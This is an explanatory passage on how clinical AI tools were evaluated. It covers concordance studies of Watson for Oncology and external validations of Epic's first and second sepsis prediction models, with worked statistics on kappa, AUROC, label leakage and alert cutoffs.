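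In a study of 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients by Wu and colleagues, Watson and the doctors agreed in 56% of cases. In 48% of the disagreements, the doctors' clinical judgment differed from Watson's advice. In 33%, the doctors found the advice inconsistent with the US guidelines Watson was supposed to represent. The recommended treatment was unavailable in China in 11%, and Watson did not include the doctors' choice in 8%. These last two reasons together explain only about a fifth of the disagreements, less than the share the doctors attributed to inconsistency with US guidelines.

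### Pooled rates

Zhou and colleagues combined nine studies from China, India and South Korea. They report that Watson's advice matched doctors' decisions in 81.52% of cases when amber options counted as agreement, and in 52.74% when only green ones did. The first figure covers 1,807 patients and the second 2,463, mainly because the large Korean colon study did not report amber separately. For the 1,738 patients with complete data, the rates were 84.12% and 55.18%. The 81.52% also appears to be a mistake, because the paper's counts by cancer stage add up to 1,522 agreements among the 1,807 patients, or 84.2%.

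Watson usually rated the board's treatment as acceptable, but listed it among its first choices much less often. The average agreement rates on these two measures differed by almost 30 percentage points. An American oncologist might have disagreed with the board in a similar way, since oncologists at different hospitals also rank acceptable treatments differently.

Later studies lowered the average. The counts that Oehring and colleagues give for 18 studies come to 73% agreement, counting amber options as agreement. This combined figure does not describe any particular hospital, and the studies tested different versions of Watson, including 16.9 at Gachon Gil, 17.3 to 17.11 at Ruijin and 18.3 at Qingdao.

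In 2026, Wu and colleagues reviewed 26 Watson studies and reported that the software agreed with doctors in 23.2% to 95.83% of cases. They did not calculate an average because the studies were too different. The highest rate represents 23 of 24 ovarian cancer patients. The lowest comes from 95 Korean women with breast cancer and reflects the lack of a gene expression test, which measures gene activity in the tumor and helps doctors decide whether chemotherapy is worthwhile. Kim (2018), in *Gene expression assay and Watson for Oncology for optimization of treatment*, concluded that Watson had limited use for these patients without the test. The review's table also includes a rate below the reported range, 11.9% for 42 Chinese patients with stomach cancer.

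### Agreement by chance

The more treatments Watson rates as acceptable, the more likely a doctor is to agree with it by chance. Suppose a patient has four plausible treatments and Watson rates three of them green or amber. A doctor who picked one of the four at random would agree with Watson 75% of the time. Counting only green options as agreement reduces the problem but does not remove it, because Watson sometimes rated several treatments green.

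Agreement is also easy when most patients get the same treatment. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that would arise by chance if each side chose each treatment as often as it actually does, but without regard to the patient:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In an invented example, a tool and a group of doctors each choose between treatments A and B for 100 patients.

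| | Doctors choose A | Doctors choose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool chooses A | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Tool chooses B | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The tool and the doctors agree on 80 of the 100 patients. Each chooses A 85% of the time, so by chance both would choose A for 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of patients and B for 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 74.5%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22. This low value reflects a real weakness in the tool, which chose B for only 5 of the 15 patients who the doctors thought needed it.

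Kim and colleagues calculated a kappa comparing whether Watson's plan and the board's plan followed US guidelines for each of their 69 colorectal patients. Watson's plan did for 64 patients and the board's for 67. The kappa was 0.255, which fits agreement on 64 patients, or 93%. Since nearly every plan followed the guidelines, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 90%.

Kappa also has drawbacks. It can be low for two excellent doctors if almost all their patients need the same treatment. Its basic form also gives a disagreement between two similar drugs the same weight as one between surgery and no surgery, although only the second is likely to matter much to the patient.

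### Survival in Qingdao

To find out whether disagreement mattered, Tian and colleagues followed all 235 patients in Qingdao until January 2019, by which time 70 had died. Average survival was 30.0 months for patients whose treatment was on Watson's green or amber lists and 16.4 months for the others. After the researchers adjusted for cancer stage, how abnormal the tumor cells looked and whether the tumor had a protein called HER2, the risk of death at any given time in the agreement group was about 37% of the risk in the other group.

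This does not show that following Watson would have saved lives. The researchers entered patients' details into Watson after treatment, so the two groups differ in whether the board's choice was on Watson's lists. Boards are more likely to choose an unusual treatment when a case is difficult, and difficult cases tend to have worse outcomes whatever the treatment. In the agreement group, 21% of patients had stage I or II cancer, compared with 8% in the other group. Adjusting for stage helps but cannot account for everything the board knew about a patient.

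The treatments also give reason to doubt that departing from Watson's advice explains the difference in survival. About half of the patients in the disagreement group received S-1 with oxaliplatin, which Tian and colleagues consider a reasonable alternative to a combination that Watson offered. If they are right, switching those patients to Watson's choice could hardly have changed their survival so much.

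Aikemu and colleagues also found better survival in the agreement group in Shanghai. They thought the other patients' older age and more complex disease had probably played a crucial part, but they did not rule out that the software could improve decisions. A randomized trial in which only some doctors saw Watson's advice could have separated the two explanations.

### A blinded panel in Bangkok

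An ordinary concordance study counts the local doctor's choice as correct even if it was a poor one. Suwanvecho and colleagues instead asked a panel of experienced oncologists at Bumrungrad hospital to judge both the doctors' choices and Watson's. The researchers paired the treatments patients had received in 2017 and 2018 with Watson's green options, forming 313 pairs. The two treatments were identical in 166 pairs. The panel assessed the other 147 without knowing which treatment came from the software.

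The panel found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 pairs and the doctors' choice unacceptable in 47. These figures include 28 pairs in which it rejected both. In 32 pairs it accepted both but preferred one, Watson's in 18 and the doctors' in 14. In one case, the panel thought Watson's drug for advanced lung cancer was more effective than the one the patient had received. In another, it rejected Watson's chemotherapy as too toxic for a 75-year-old.

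The local doctors did better than the software, but a panel of senior colleagues at their own hospital still rejected 15% of their choices. An ordinary concordance study would have counted some of Watson's better suggestions as failures. Some of the rejected treatments may have been acceptable when the doctors chose them, because practice had changed by the time the panel met in 2019.

The panel defined "acceptable" as complying with Bumrungrad's own practices, so an equally good treatment that was unfamiliar there could fail. However, the researchers made the test easier for Watson by including only cases in which its options were available in Thailand. They also assumed that a treatment was acceptable if Watson's recommendation matched the doctors' choice, so the panel could not have caught a shared mistake.

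### Novices and experts in New Jersey

Watson's makers intended it to advise doctors, so its effect on their decisions matters more than how often its choices match theirs. McNamara and colleagues tested this effect at a cancer center in Hackensack, New Jersey, with 88 cases of breast cancer in postmenopausal women. Three breast cancer specialists and ten oncologists who mainly treated other cancers chose treatments for some of the cases. They then saw Watson's options, along with data on how similar US patients had fared, and chose again.

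The specialists hardly changed their decisions. Their choices were green or amber 89.7% of the time before they saw the advice and 88.5% afterwards. The other oncologists, whom the study calls novices, changed 39% of their decisions, and their rate rose from 75.5% to 95.3%. McNamara and colleagues conclude that the software improved the novices' treatment decisions.

The study measured agreement with Watson, so the result shows that the novices followed the advice. Many of their changes were probably improvements, because the specialists also agreed with Watson most of the time. But the novices ended up agreeing with it more often than the specialists did, which suggests that they sometimes followed it where a specialist would not have. Seven of the 88 cases accounted for 59% of the specialists' disagreements with Watson. The study does not report whether the novices' final choices in those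 cases matched the specialists' or Watson's.

One specialist, who had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering until five years earlier, chose a green option 84% of the time, compared with 75% for her colleagues. With three doctors the difference could easily be chance, but it is what one would expect if Watson had learned that hospital's habits as well as general American practice.

### What agreement can prove

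Tupasela and Di Nucci argued in 2020 that concordance is poor evidence for a tool like Watson because it does not measure what happens to patients. If the software and the doctors agree, both may have chosen the best treatment, in which case the doctors have learned nothing new. Both may also have chosen a bad one, and then the agreement gives the doctors false confidence. If they disagree, following the software could save lives if it is right, but would harm patients if the doctors are right. A concordance rate does not show whether the software or the doctors chose well.

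A tool can be useful without being better than a good tumor board. S.P. Somashekhar, who led the Manipal study, said in an investigation reprinted by Scientific American that for every case his board discussed, there were five it didn't have time for. If Watson reliably gave the same advice as the board, it could give those other patients something close to the board's judgment.

Agreement is also better evidence than it would be if the four possibilities were equally likely. Suppose one of four treatments is best, the board picks it 90% of the time and the tool 80%, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other three treatments. Both pick the best treatment in 72% of cases and the same wrong one in less than 1%, so when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time.

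This calculation depends on the board being good and on its mistakes being independent of Watson's. That independence is doubtful, because Watson's trainers and many of the boards relied on the same US guidelines and trials. If a guideline is wrong or does not suit local patients, Watson and the board can make the same mistake. The reply is therefore strongest where separate evidence shows that the board's patients do well, and Tupasela and Di Nucci were right to ask for outcome data.

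Disagreement can be useful too, if it makes doctors reconsider. Emani and colleagues describe an Indian tumor board that changed its decision in 136 of 1,000 cases after seeing Watson's information. In 55% of those cases, the reason was recent evidence about newer treatments. This supports the software better than a high concordance rate does, because it shows that the board learned something it considered important. The figures don't measure whether the patients benefited. Coiera had made the same point about the Manipal study, which had no data on how changed decisions affected patients.

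### Bangkok and Ulaanbaatar

Watson's advice can match doctors' decisions at a high rate because a hospital has added its own treatments to the software. Bumrungrad customized Watson in this way. Its oncologists, for example, followed Japanese rather than American guidelines for stomach cancer. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson program there, told the reporters that the doctors could find the result redundant, since they had just taught the software their own treatments and had little interest in seeing it recommend them.

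This kind of customization is bound to increase agreement. It removes advice the hospital cannot follow, such as a recommendation for a drug it cannot get, but it can also remove unfamiliar suggestions that doctors might learn from. A hospital that copied all of its own decisions into the software would reach 100% concordance even if those decisions were poor.

Chen considered the modified system far more valuable at UB Songdo in Ulaanbaatar, the Mongolian hospital without an oncologist, in which Chen's company held a majority stake. Doctors there followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. That is higher than any rate from the hospitals with tumor boards, but it measures deference, because the doctors had no independent opinion to compare with the advice. They would probably have followed bad advice almost as often as good advice.

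The software may still have helped patients in Ulaanbaatar a great deal, even with a modest number of errors, because the alternative was a generalist with little or no cancer training. But its advice reflected the habits of two hospitals abroad, and nobody in the city had the training to notice when a treatment depended on drugs, scans or follow-up care that patients could not get.

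## The first Epic Sepsis Model in US hospitals

The New York specialists who trained Watson for Oncology knew they were teaching it their own preferences. The sepsis model from Epic Systems, the leading US vendor of electronic health records, also learned partly from doctors' judgment, although predicting an illness sounds more neutral. It was trained on hospital records, which show what doctors noticed and did as well as how sick the patients were.

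Hundreds of US hospitals used the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic released a second version in November 2022, so the results below mostly describe past use, although one Houston health system turned on the first version the following month.

### An illness without a test

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) notes that sepsis has no standard test. Doctors therefore infer it from signs such as fever, a racing heart, low blood pressure and a high level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. All of these signs have other causes. A blood culture, which checks whether bacteria grow from a blood sample, usually takes a day or more and can miss the infection.

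About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis, and early antibiotics and fluids improve the odds of survival. Doctors therefore often start treatment when they only suspect sepsis, and US quality measures encourage this by rewarding hospitals that treat early. An alert is most useful if it comes before the doctor suspects sepsis.

### What Epic built

Epic developed the model from about 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Healthcare Innovation reported that the encounters came from three health systems and dated from 2013 to 2015. The systems are anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily compare the systems' patients and practices with those of other hospitals.

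The model is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each input, such as age, heart rate or a blood result, by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)).

Here the x's are the inputs and the b's are the weights. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best reproduce the labels in the training records. The penalty keeps each weight small unless the data strongly support a large one, which makes the model less likely to pick up chance patterns in the training data. Epic then froze the weights, so every hospital got the same ones.

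The software turned the probability into a score from 0 to 100 and typically updated it every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic suggested an alert cutoff between 5 and 8 and left the choice to each hospital.

The model's inputs included diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medications such as antibiotics. Epic took its sepsis labels from billing codes, which hospital staff assign to a stay to bill the insurer. It defined the time of onset as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work.

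### How a model can learn suspicion

Suppose a patient with pneumonia develops a fever at 9 a.m. A doctor orders antibiotics at 11 a.m., and the patient's kidneys begin to fail at 2 p.m. Under Epic's definition, sepsis began at 11 a.m., when the doctor acted. If the doctor had missed the signs and nobody had written "sepsis" in the notes, the stay would probably have had no sepsis code. Epic would then have trained the model on that stay as an example of a patient without sepsis.

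Andrew Wong, who tested the model at the University of Michigan, wrote in an email to MedCity News that the model "is essentially trained to identify which patients will be billed for sepsis" (*Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed*, 2021). Billing habits differ between hospitals and even between departments, so a model trained on three health systems' codes partly reflects how those three wrote up their cases.

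Doctors' suspicion can also affect the score through the model's inputs. Suppose a hypothetical patient's weighted inputs add up to −4, which gives a probability of 1.8%, or a score of about 2. If the doctor then orders antibiotics, and that order has a weight of 2, the sum rises to −2 and the probability to 11.9%. The score is now about 12, above a cutoff of 6, so an alert goes off even though the patient's condition hasn't changed. The alert may go to the same doctor who just ordered the drug.

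Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer gets into the inputs. It can make a model look accurate on old records even if it gives doctors little new information. It also makes the model harder to use at other hospitals. A blood culture order is strong evidence of sepsis where doctors order cultures only when they are seriously worried, but much weaker evidence where they order them for everyone with a fever. A model with fixed weights treats the two orders alike.

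Epic had a practical reason to use codes and order times, which are already in every record. Having doctors review 405,000 encounters would have taken an enormous amount of work, and the doctors would often have disagreed.

### The 2021 Michigan test

Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, ran an early outside test of the model at five Colorado hospitals. They used billing codes to decide who had sepsis. Over 8,206 hospitalizations, the model reached an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. But the Epic score reached the cutoff a median of 7 hours after staff had first drawn blood to measure lactate. By then, the hospitals' own sepsis program may already have identified some of the patients.

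Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan published a larger test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. It covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers identified sepsis using clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), rather than billing codes alone. They excluded hospitalizations in which the model's alerts could have reached staff, so the alerts could not have changed the care they were studying. For each hospitalization with sepsis, they counted only the model's scores from before the sepsis began.

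The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, not the share it classifies correctly, though several accounts, including the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, describe the result as sorting patients correctly 63% of the time.

At a cutoff of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations, or roughly 6,900. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, of which the model flagged 843, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed 1,709. The positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

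Many of the correct alerts would have come too late to help. Patients had gone without timely antibiotics in only 183 of the 843 cases, according to Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021). An alert could have made the most difference for these patients, about one for every 38 hospitalizations the model flagged.

False alarms also burden staff. Anand Habib, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study, described a patient with a rapidly worsening lung disease who was short of breath and had a fast heart rate. Two or three times a day, the software warned that this patient might be septic. Habib told an interviewer that the warnings distressed the nurses, who kept wondering whether they were failing the patient.

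### Epic's reply and the dispute over definitions

Singh and Epic defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, but thought its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. Comparing 0.63 with Epic's figures therefore partly means comparing two definitions. Michigan's criteria are not definitive either, but they do not depend on what a hospital chose to bill.

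Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup without the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. It said that a cutoff of 6 suited a rapid response team that wanted to screen broadly, while doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. The company also pointed to the 183 patients whom the model would probably have caught, and said that it could identify sepsis up to four hours before clinicians did. In a longer statement in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, Epic added that its customers could see the full formula and inputs.

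The argument about the cutoff is weak. Six was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan's hospital committee had chosen it for real alerts. A higher cutoff would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases. Changing the cutoff could not have changed the AUROC, which does not depend on it.

Raising the cutoff also delays the alert. EHRIntelligence described a study in which clinicians had acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher cutoffs of 8 to 10.

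Epic's point about the 183 patients is better. If the alerts had led to earlier treatment for even some of them, a hospital might reasonably have accepted many false alarms. That depends on how much staff time each alert takes and whether staff still respond after dozens of false ones, neither of which a study of old records can measure.

### Scores from before the doctors acted

Another Michigan team, which included Singh, then evaluated how well the model performed before anyone suspected sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) covered 77,582 adult hospitalizations from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis.

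Medical records don't directly show what a doctor suspects, so the researchers treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs of suspicion. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers then evaluated the model three times, each time using scores from a shorter part of the patient's stay. They used the highest score in each period because an alert goes off the first time a score passes the cutoff.

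| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The apparently excellent result in the first row includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. The second row is close to the 2021 result. In the third row, the model ranked patients no better than random guessing. A flagged patient had about a 5% chance of sepsis, roughly the same as any patient in the study.

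The first two rows cover the same patients and use the same definition of sepsis, yet the AUROC falls by 0.25 when later scores are excluded. The timing of the scores could therefore account for the whole gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's in the older dispute, even if billing codes had been perfectly accurate.

One of two reasons Kamran and colleagues give for the fall to 0.47 is that the model relied on signs of what clinicians were thinking. The AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers removed only the scores that followed a blood culture order, and 0.61 when they removed only those that followed an order for fluids. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so one would expect this pattern from a model that picks up their suspicion.

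The other reason is that less is known about a patient early in a stay. At the first of the four orders, the record of a typical patient with sepsis contained 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria.

To separate the difficulty of the task from the Epic model's dependence on doctors' actions, the researchers built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the simple model is a fair guide, the task became harder, which explains more than half of the fall in Epic's AUROC. The rest probably reflects that dependence. The simple model's result also suggests that early sepsis is hard to predict from these records by any method.

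The test may also have somewhat lowered both models' results. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, while patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. Their longer stays gave patients without sepsis many more chances to reach a high score, which lowers the AUROC. Longer stays also create more chances for real alerts, so the comparison reflects what staff experience, even if it understates how well a single score identifies sepsis.

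The study took place at one academic hospital with experienced staff. A model that adds nothing to their judgment could still help where doctors are slower to recognize sepsis. Singh had told Contagion in 2021 that such models may bring little benefit where care is already good.

### Emergency departments in Houston and Cleveland

The Houston health system that adopted the first version in December 2022 tested it over the following year in two county emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits, 4.9% of which triggered an alert. The model flagged about 41% of the patients with sepsis during the visit or any hospital stay that followed, but half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Because the alerts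 were live, they may have prompted some of the antibiotics and cultures that the researchers used to define sepsis, which makes the timing less certain.

An experiment at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, had a better result. Between August and December 2019, MetroHealth randomly assigned emergency patients to usual care, either alone or with the model's warnings. The warnings appeared in the record and also went to the emergency department's pharmacists, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model used at 100+ hospitals has conflicting results*. MetroHealth reported that patients whose care included the warnings got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of the hospital.

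This is stronger evidence than an AUROC, because it measures what happened to patients, and the groups differed only by chance and by the warnings. It suggests that even a mediocre score can help if it prompts the right person to act quickly. But the experiment tested the score and the message to the pharmacist together, so the model's own contribution is unknown. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

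### Nine hospitals in one network

These studies may disagree partly because of real differences between hospitals. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University compared the model's performance at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for each hospital.

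| Hospital | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. A cancer patient on chemotherapy may have a fast heart rate and abnormal blood counts with or without an infection. They concluded that such models might be most useful at hospitals with patients who are less severely ill.

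It is hard to tell which of the three traits matters, because they tend to occur together and there are only nine hospitals. The pattern also has exceptions, such as hospital H, which had less sepsis than hospital E but a much lower AUROC. AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 within this single network, so a good result at one hospital is weak evidence of how the model will perform at another. All nine hospitals fell below Epic's reported range.

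The study period also covered the first two years of COVID-19, which can look like sepsis. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes how the model's alerts jumped when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. But the pandemic may not explain the low AUROCs. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite the large difference in alerts.

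### The 2026 meta-analysis

Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health, a New York hospital system, combined outside tests of Epic's prediction tools published up to August 2025. The 22 studies covered 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. For the first sepsis model, the pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

The pooled figure combines 11 results, but they come from only three studies and are not fully independent. Nine results are from the hospital network and two are from Michigan. The Michigan studies cover overlapping periods at the same institution, so some patients were probably counted twice. For the 2024 study, Patel and colleagues used the AUROC of 0.62, not the 0.47 from before doctors acted. They excluded preprints and studies without an AUROC, and the three studies do not include the Colorado or Houston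 test.

Real differences between sites or study methods, rather than chance, accounted for 99.7% of the variation between the 11 results. The average of 0.65 is therefore a poor predictor of the result at any particular hospital. Patel and colleagues recommend that a hospital first run such a model with its scores hidden from staff, then choose a cutoff based on the hospital's own results.

Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, did almost as well in outside tests as at Epic's own sites, with a pooled AUROC of 0.79 against 0.80. One plausible reason is that hospitals can agree more easily on whether a patient died or moved to intensive care than on whether a patient had sepsis. Definitions can't be the whole explanation, though, because missed appointments are easy to define and Epic's model for predicting them also did much worse in outside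 tests, with an AUROC of 0.62 against Epic's figure of 0.77.

Epic responded that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. It said that the findings agreed with its own advice to validate and customize models locally, and that hospitals could adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. This is a fair objection to judging Epic's current software by the 0.65 figure. The company cited *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2026 test of the second version at four health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, but results also varied widely between institutions and most of the alerts were false.

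## The second Epic Sepsis Model and local retraining

Epic began work on a second version of its sepsis model in February 2021 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2022), four months before the critical Michigan study came out. The new version changed the two features that critics had blamed most, the billing-code labels and the fixed weights that every hospital shared. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes company documents that advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it on patients. Epic also made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics.

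### Trees and a new label

Instead of a weighted sum of its inputs, the second version uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110 and, if so, whether the temperature is above 38°C, with a number at the end of each path. The software fits a small tree to the training records, then fits another to reduce the errors that remain, and repeats this many times. A patient's score comes from the sum:

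F(x) = f₀ + η·t₁(x) + η·t₂(x) + … + η·t_M(x).

Here x is the patient's data, f₀ is a starting value, each t is a tree, and η is a small number that limits how much each tree counts. Trees can pick up combinations that a plain weighted sum misses. For example, a fast heart rate might raise the score a lot in a patient with a fever but hardly at all in one who has just had surgery. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic considered 900 variables and ended up with 66 inputs.

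The new label is Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition from 2016. It requires a suspected infection and failing organs. Software usually counts an infection as suspected when clinicians order antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid at around the same time. It infers organ failure from a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score, which grades how badly the lungs, kidneys and other organs are working.

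Sepsis-3 is a better label than billing codes, whose use changes for reasons unrelated to patients' health. The CDC (2018) notes that codes showed US sepsis cases rising and deaths falling between 2009 and 2014, while a count from clinical data showed both holding steady. Financial incentives and growing awareness of sepsis had affected the coding.

But the new label also has local origins. According to *Raising concerns about the Sepsis-3 definitions*, its developers derived the criteria from 1.3 million encounters at 12 hospitals in one southwestern Pennsylvania health system, then confirmed them on other US and German records. Half of the definition also still depends on what doctors do, so a patient whom nobody cultures or treats cannot count as septic, however ill.

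### Who decides what

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how local retraining worked at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in and around Boston. Epic set the model's architecture, its inputs and the settings that control the fitting. It had also chosen Sepsis-3 as the label, with advice from doctors at what it called leading US organizations. The hospital team matched each input to the field in its records where staff enter that information, and took a blank oxygen entry to mean the patient was breathing ordinary air. It then fitted the model to about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. Every hospital that retrains the model therefore uses the same kinds of information but combines them into a score in its own way.

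Hospitals also choose the cutoff and decide who gets an alert, as they could with the first version. Ochsner Health's *Revolutionizing Sepsis Management* (2024) describes a Louisiana-based health system that ran the first version in the background for about 15 months before its first hospital went live. Ochsner set different cutoffs for different levels of response and turned off alerts for hospice patients, intensive care patients and patients already on antibiotics. The last exclusion stops alerts about infections that doctors are already treating, but does not change the score. Ochsner's ratio of observed to expected sepsis deaths fell from 1.04 in 2022 to 0.87 in 2023, but Ochsner was also introducing checklists, timers and remote nurses, so how much the model contributed is unknown.

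### Results from four health systems

Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, who had worked on the critical 2021 test, helped write *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026. It covers 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had retrained the model on their own past patients. The researchers counted only scores from before a patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. To compare the sites, they set each site's cutoff at the score that gave 60% sensitivity.

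| Health system | Share with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The first version, running silently on the same patients, had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values from 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. The second version did better at every site and cutoff.

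The comparison favors the new model in two ways. The test used the definition of sepsis that only the second version had learned. Also, only the second version's alerts reached staff, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then made the patient count as septic. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch, so a large effect from this is unlikely. Neither bias seems large enough to explain the whole improvement.

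The new AUROCs are not directly comparable with the first version's older published results, such as 0.63 at Michigan, because the four-system study included people who visited an emergency department and went home within hours. Most of them have low scores and little time to reach a high one, so they are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. The first version also performed better in this study population than in most earlier tests.

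The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. Counting them as missed lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. Refitting the model does not make blood results arrive earlier, because their timing depends on the hospital's staffing and laboratory.

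### Why a borrowed cutoff misfires

Positive predictive value follows from three numbers: sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the condition.

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the share of all patients whom the model flags correctly, and the denominator is the share it flags at all. For Michigan, the correct flags are 0.60 × 0.041 = 0.0246, and the false ones are 0.17 × 0.959 = 0.163. Dividing 0.0246 by the total share flagged, 0.1876, gives about 0.13. In 10,000 encounters, staff would have to assess 1,876 flagged patients to find 246 with sepsis.

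With Michigan's sensitivity and specificity but MetroHealth's prevalence of 1.8%, the model's positive predictive value would be only about 6%. It was 20% at MetroHealth because the model raised false alarms for about 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 17% at Michigan.

This calculation assumes that the hospital knows its sensitivity and specificity, which both depend on the cutoff. A cutoff of 14 caught 60% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, while at Emory a cutoff of 37 caught the same share. If Michigan used Emory's cutoff, it would miss many patients whom its own cutoff catches. Emory would catch more cases with Michigan's cutoff but send more false alarms, perhaps far more than its nurses could handle. According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic suggests starting an evaluation at 25 and leaves the final choice to the hospital. At Michigan, a cutoff of 25 would have missed more than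 40% of the cases.

The scores differ so much partly because they are not probabilities. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, and each round of retraining can stretch or compress the scale. Patients also differ between hospitals, so even with an identical scale, a hospital with many transplant and cancer patients would see high scores in more patients without sepsis than a community hospital would.

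A suitable cutoff also depends on how the hospital handles repeated alerts. Because the model keeps updating its scores, the same patient can set off many alerts. In the four health systems, staff would have faced 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but cannot make the remaining ones more accurate.

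### One model, three definitions

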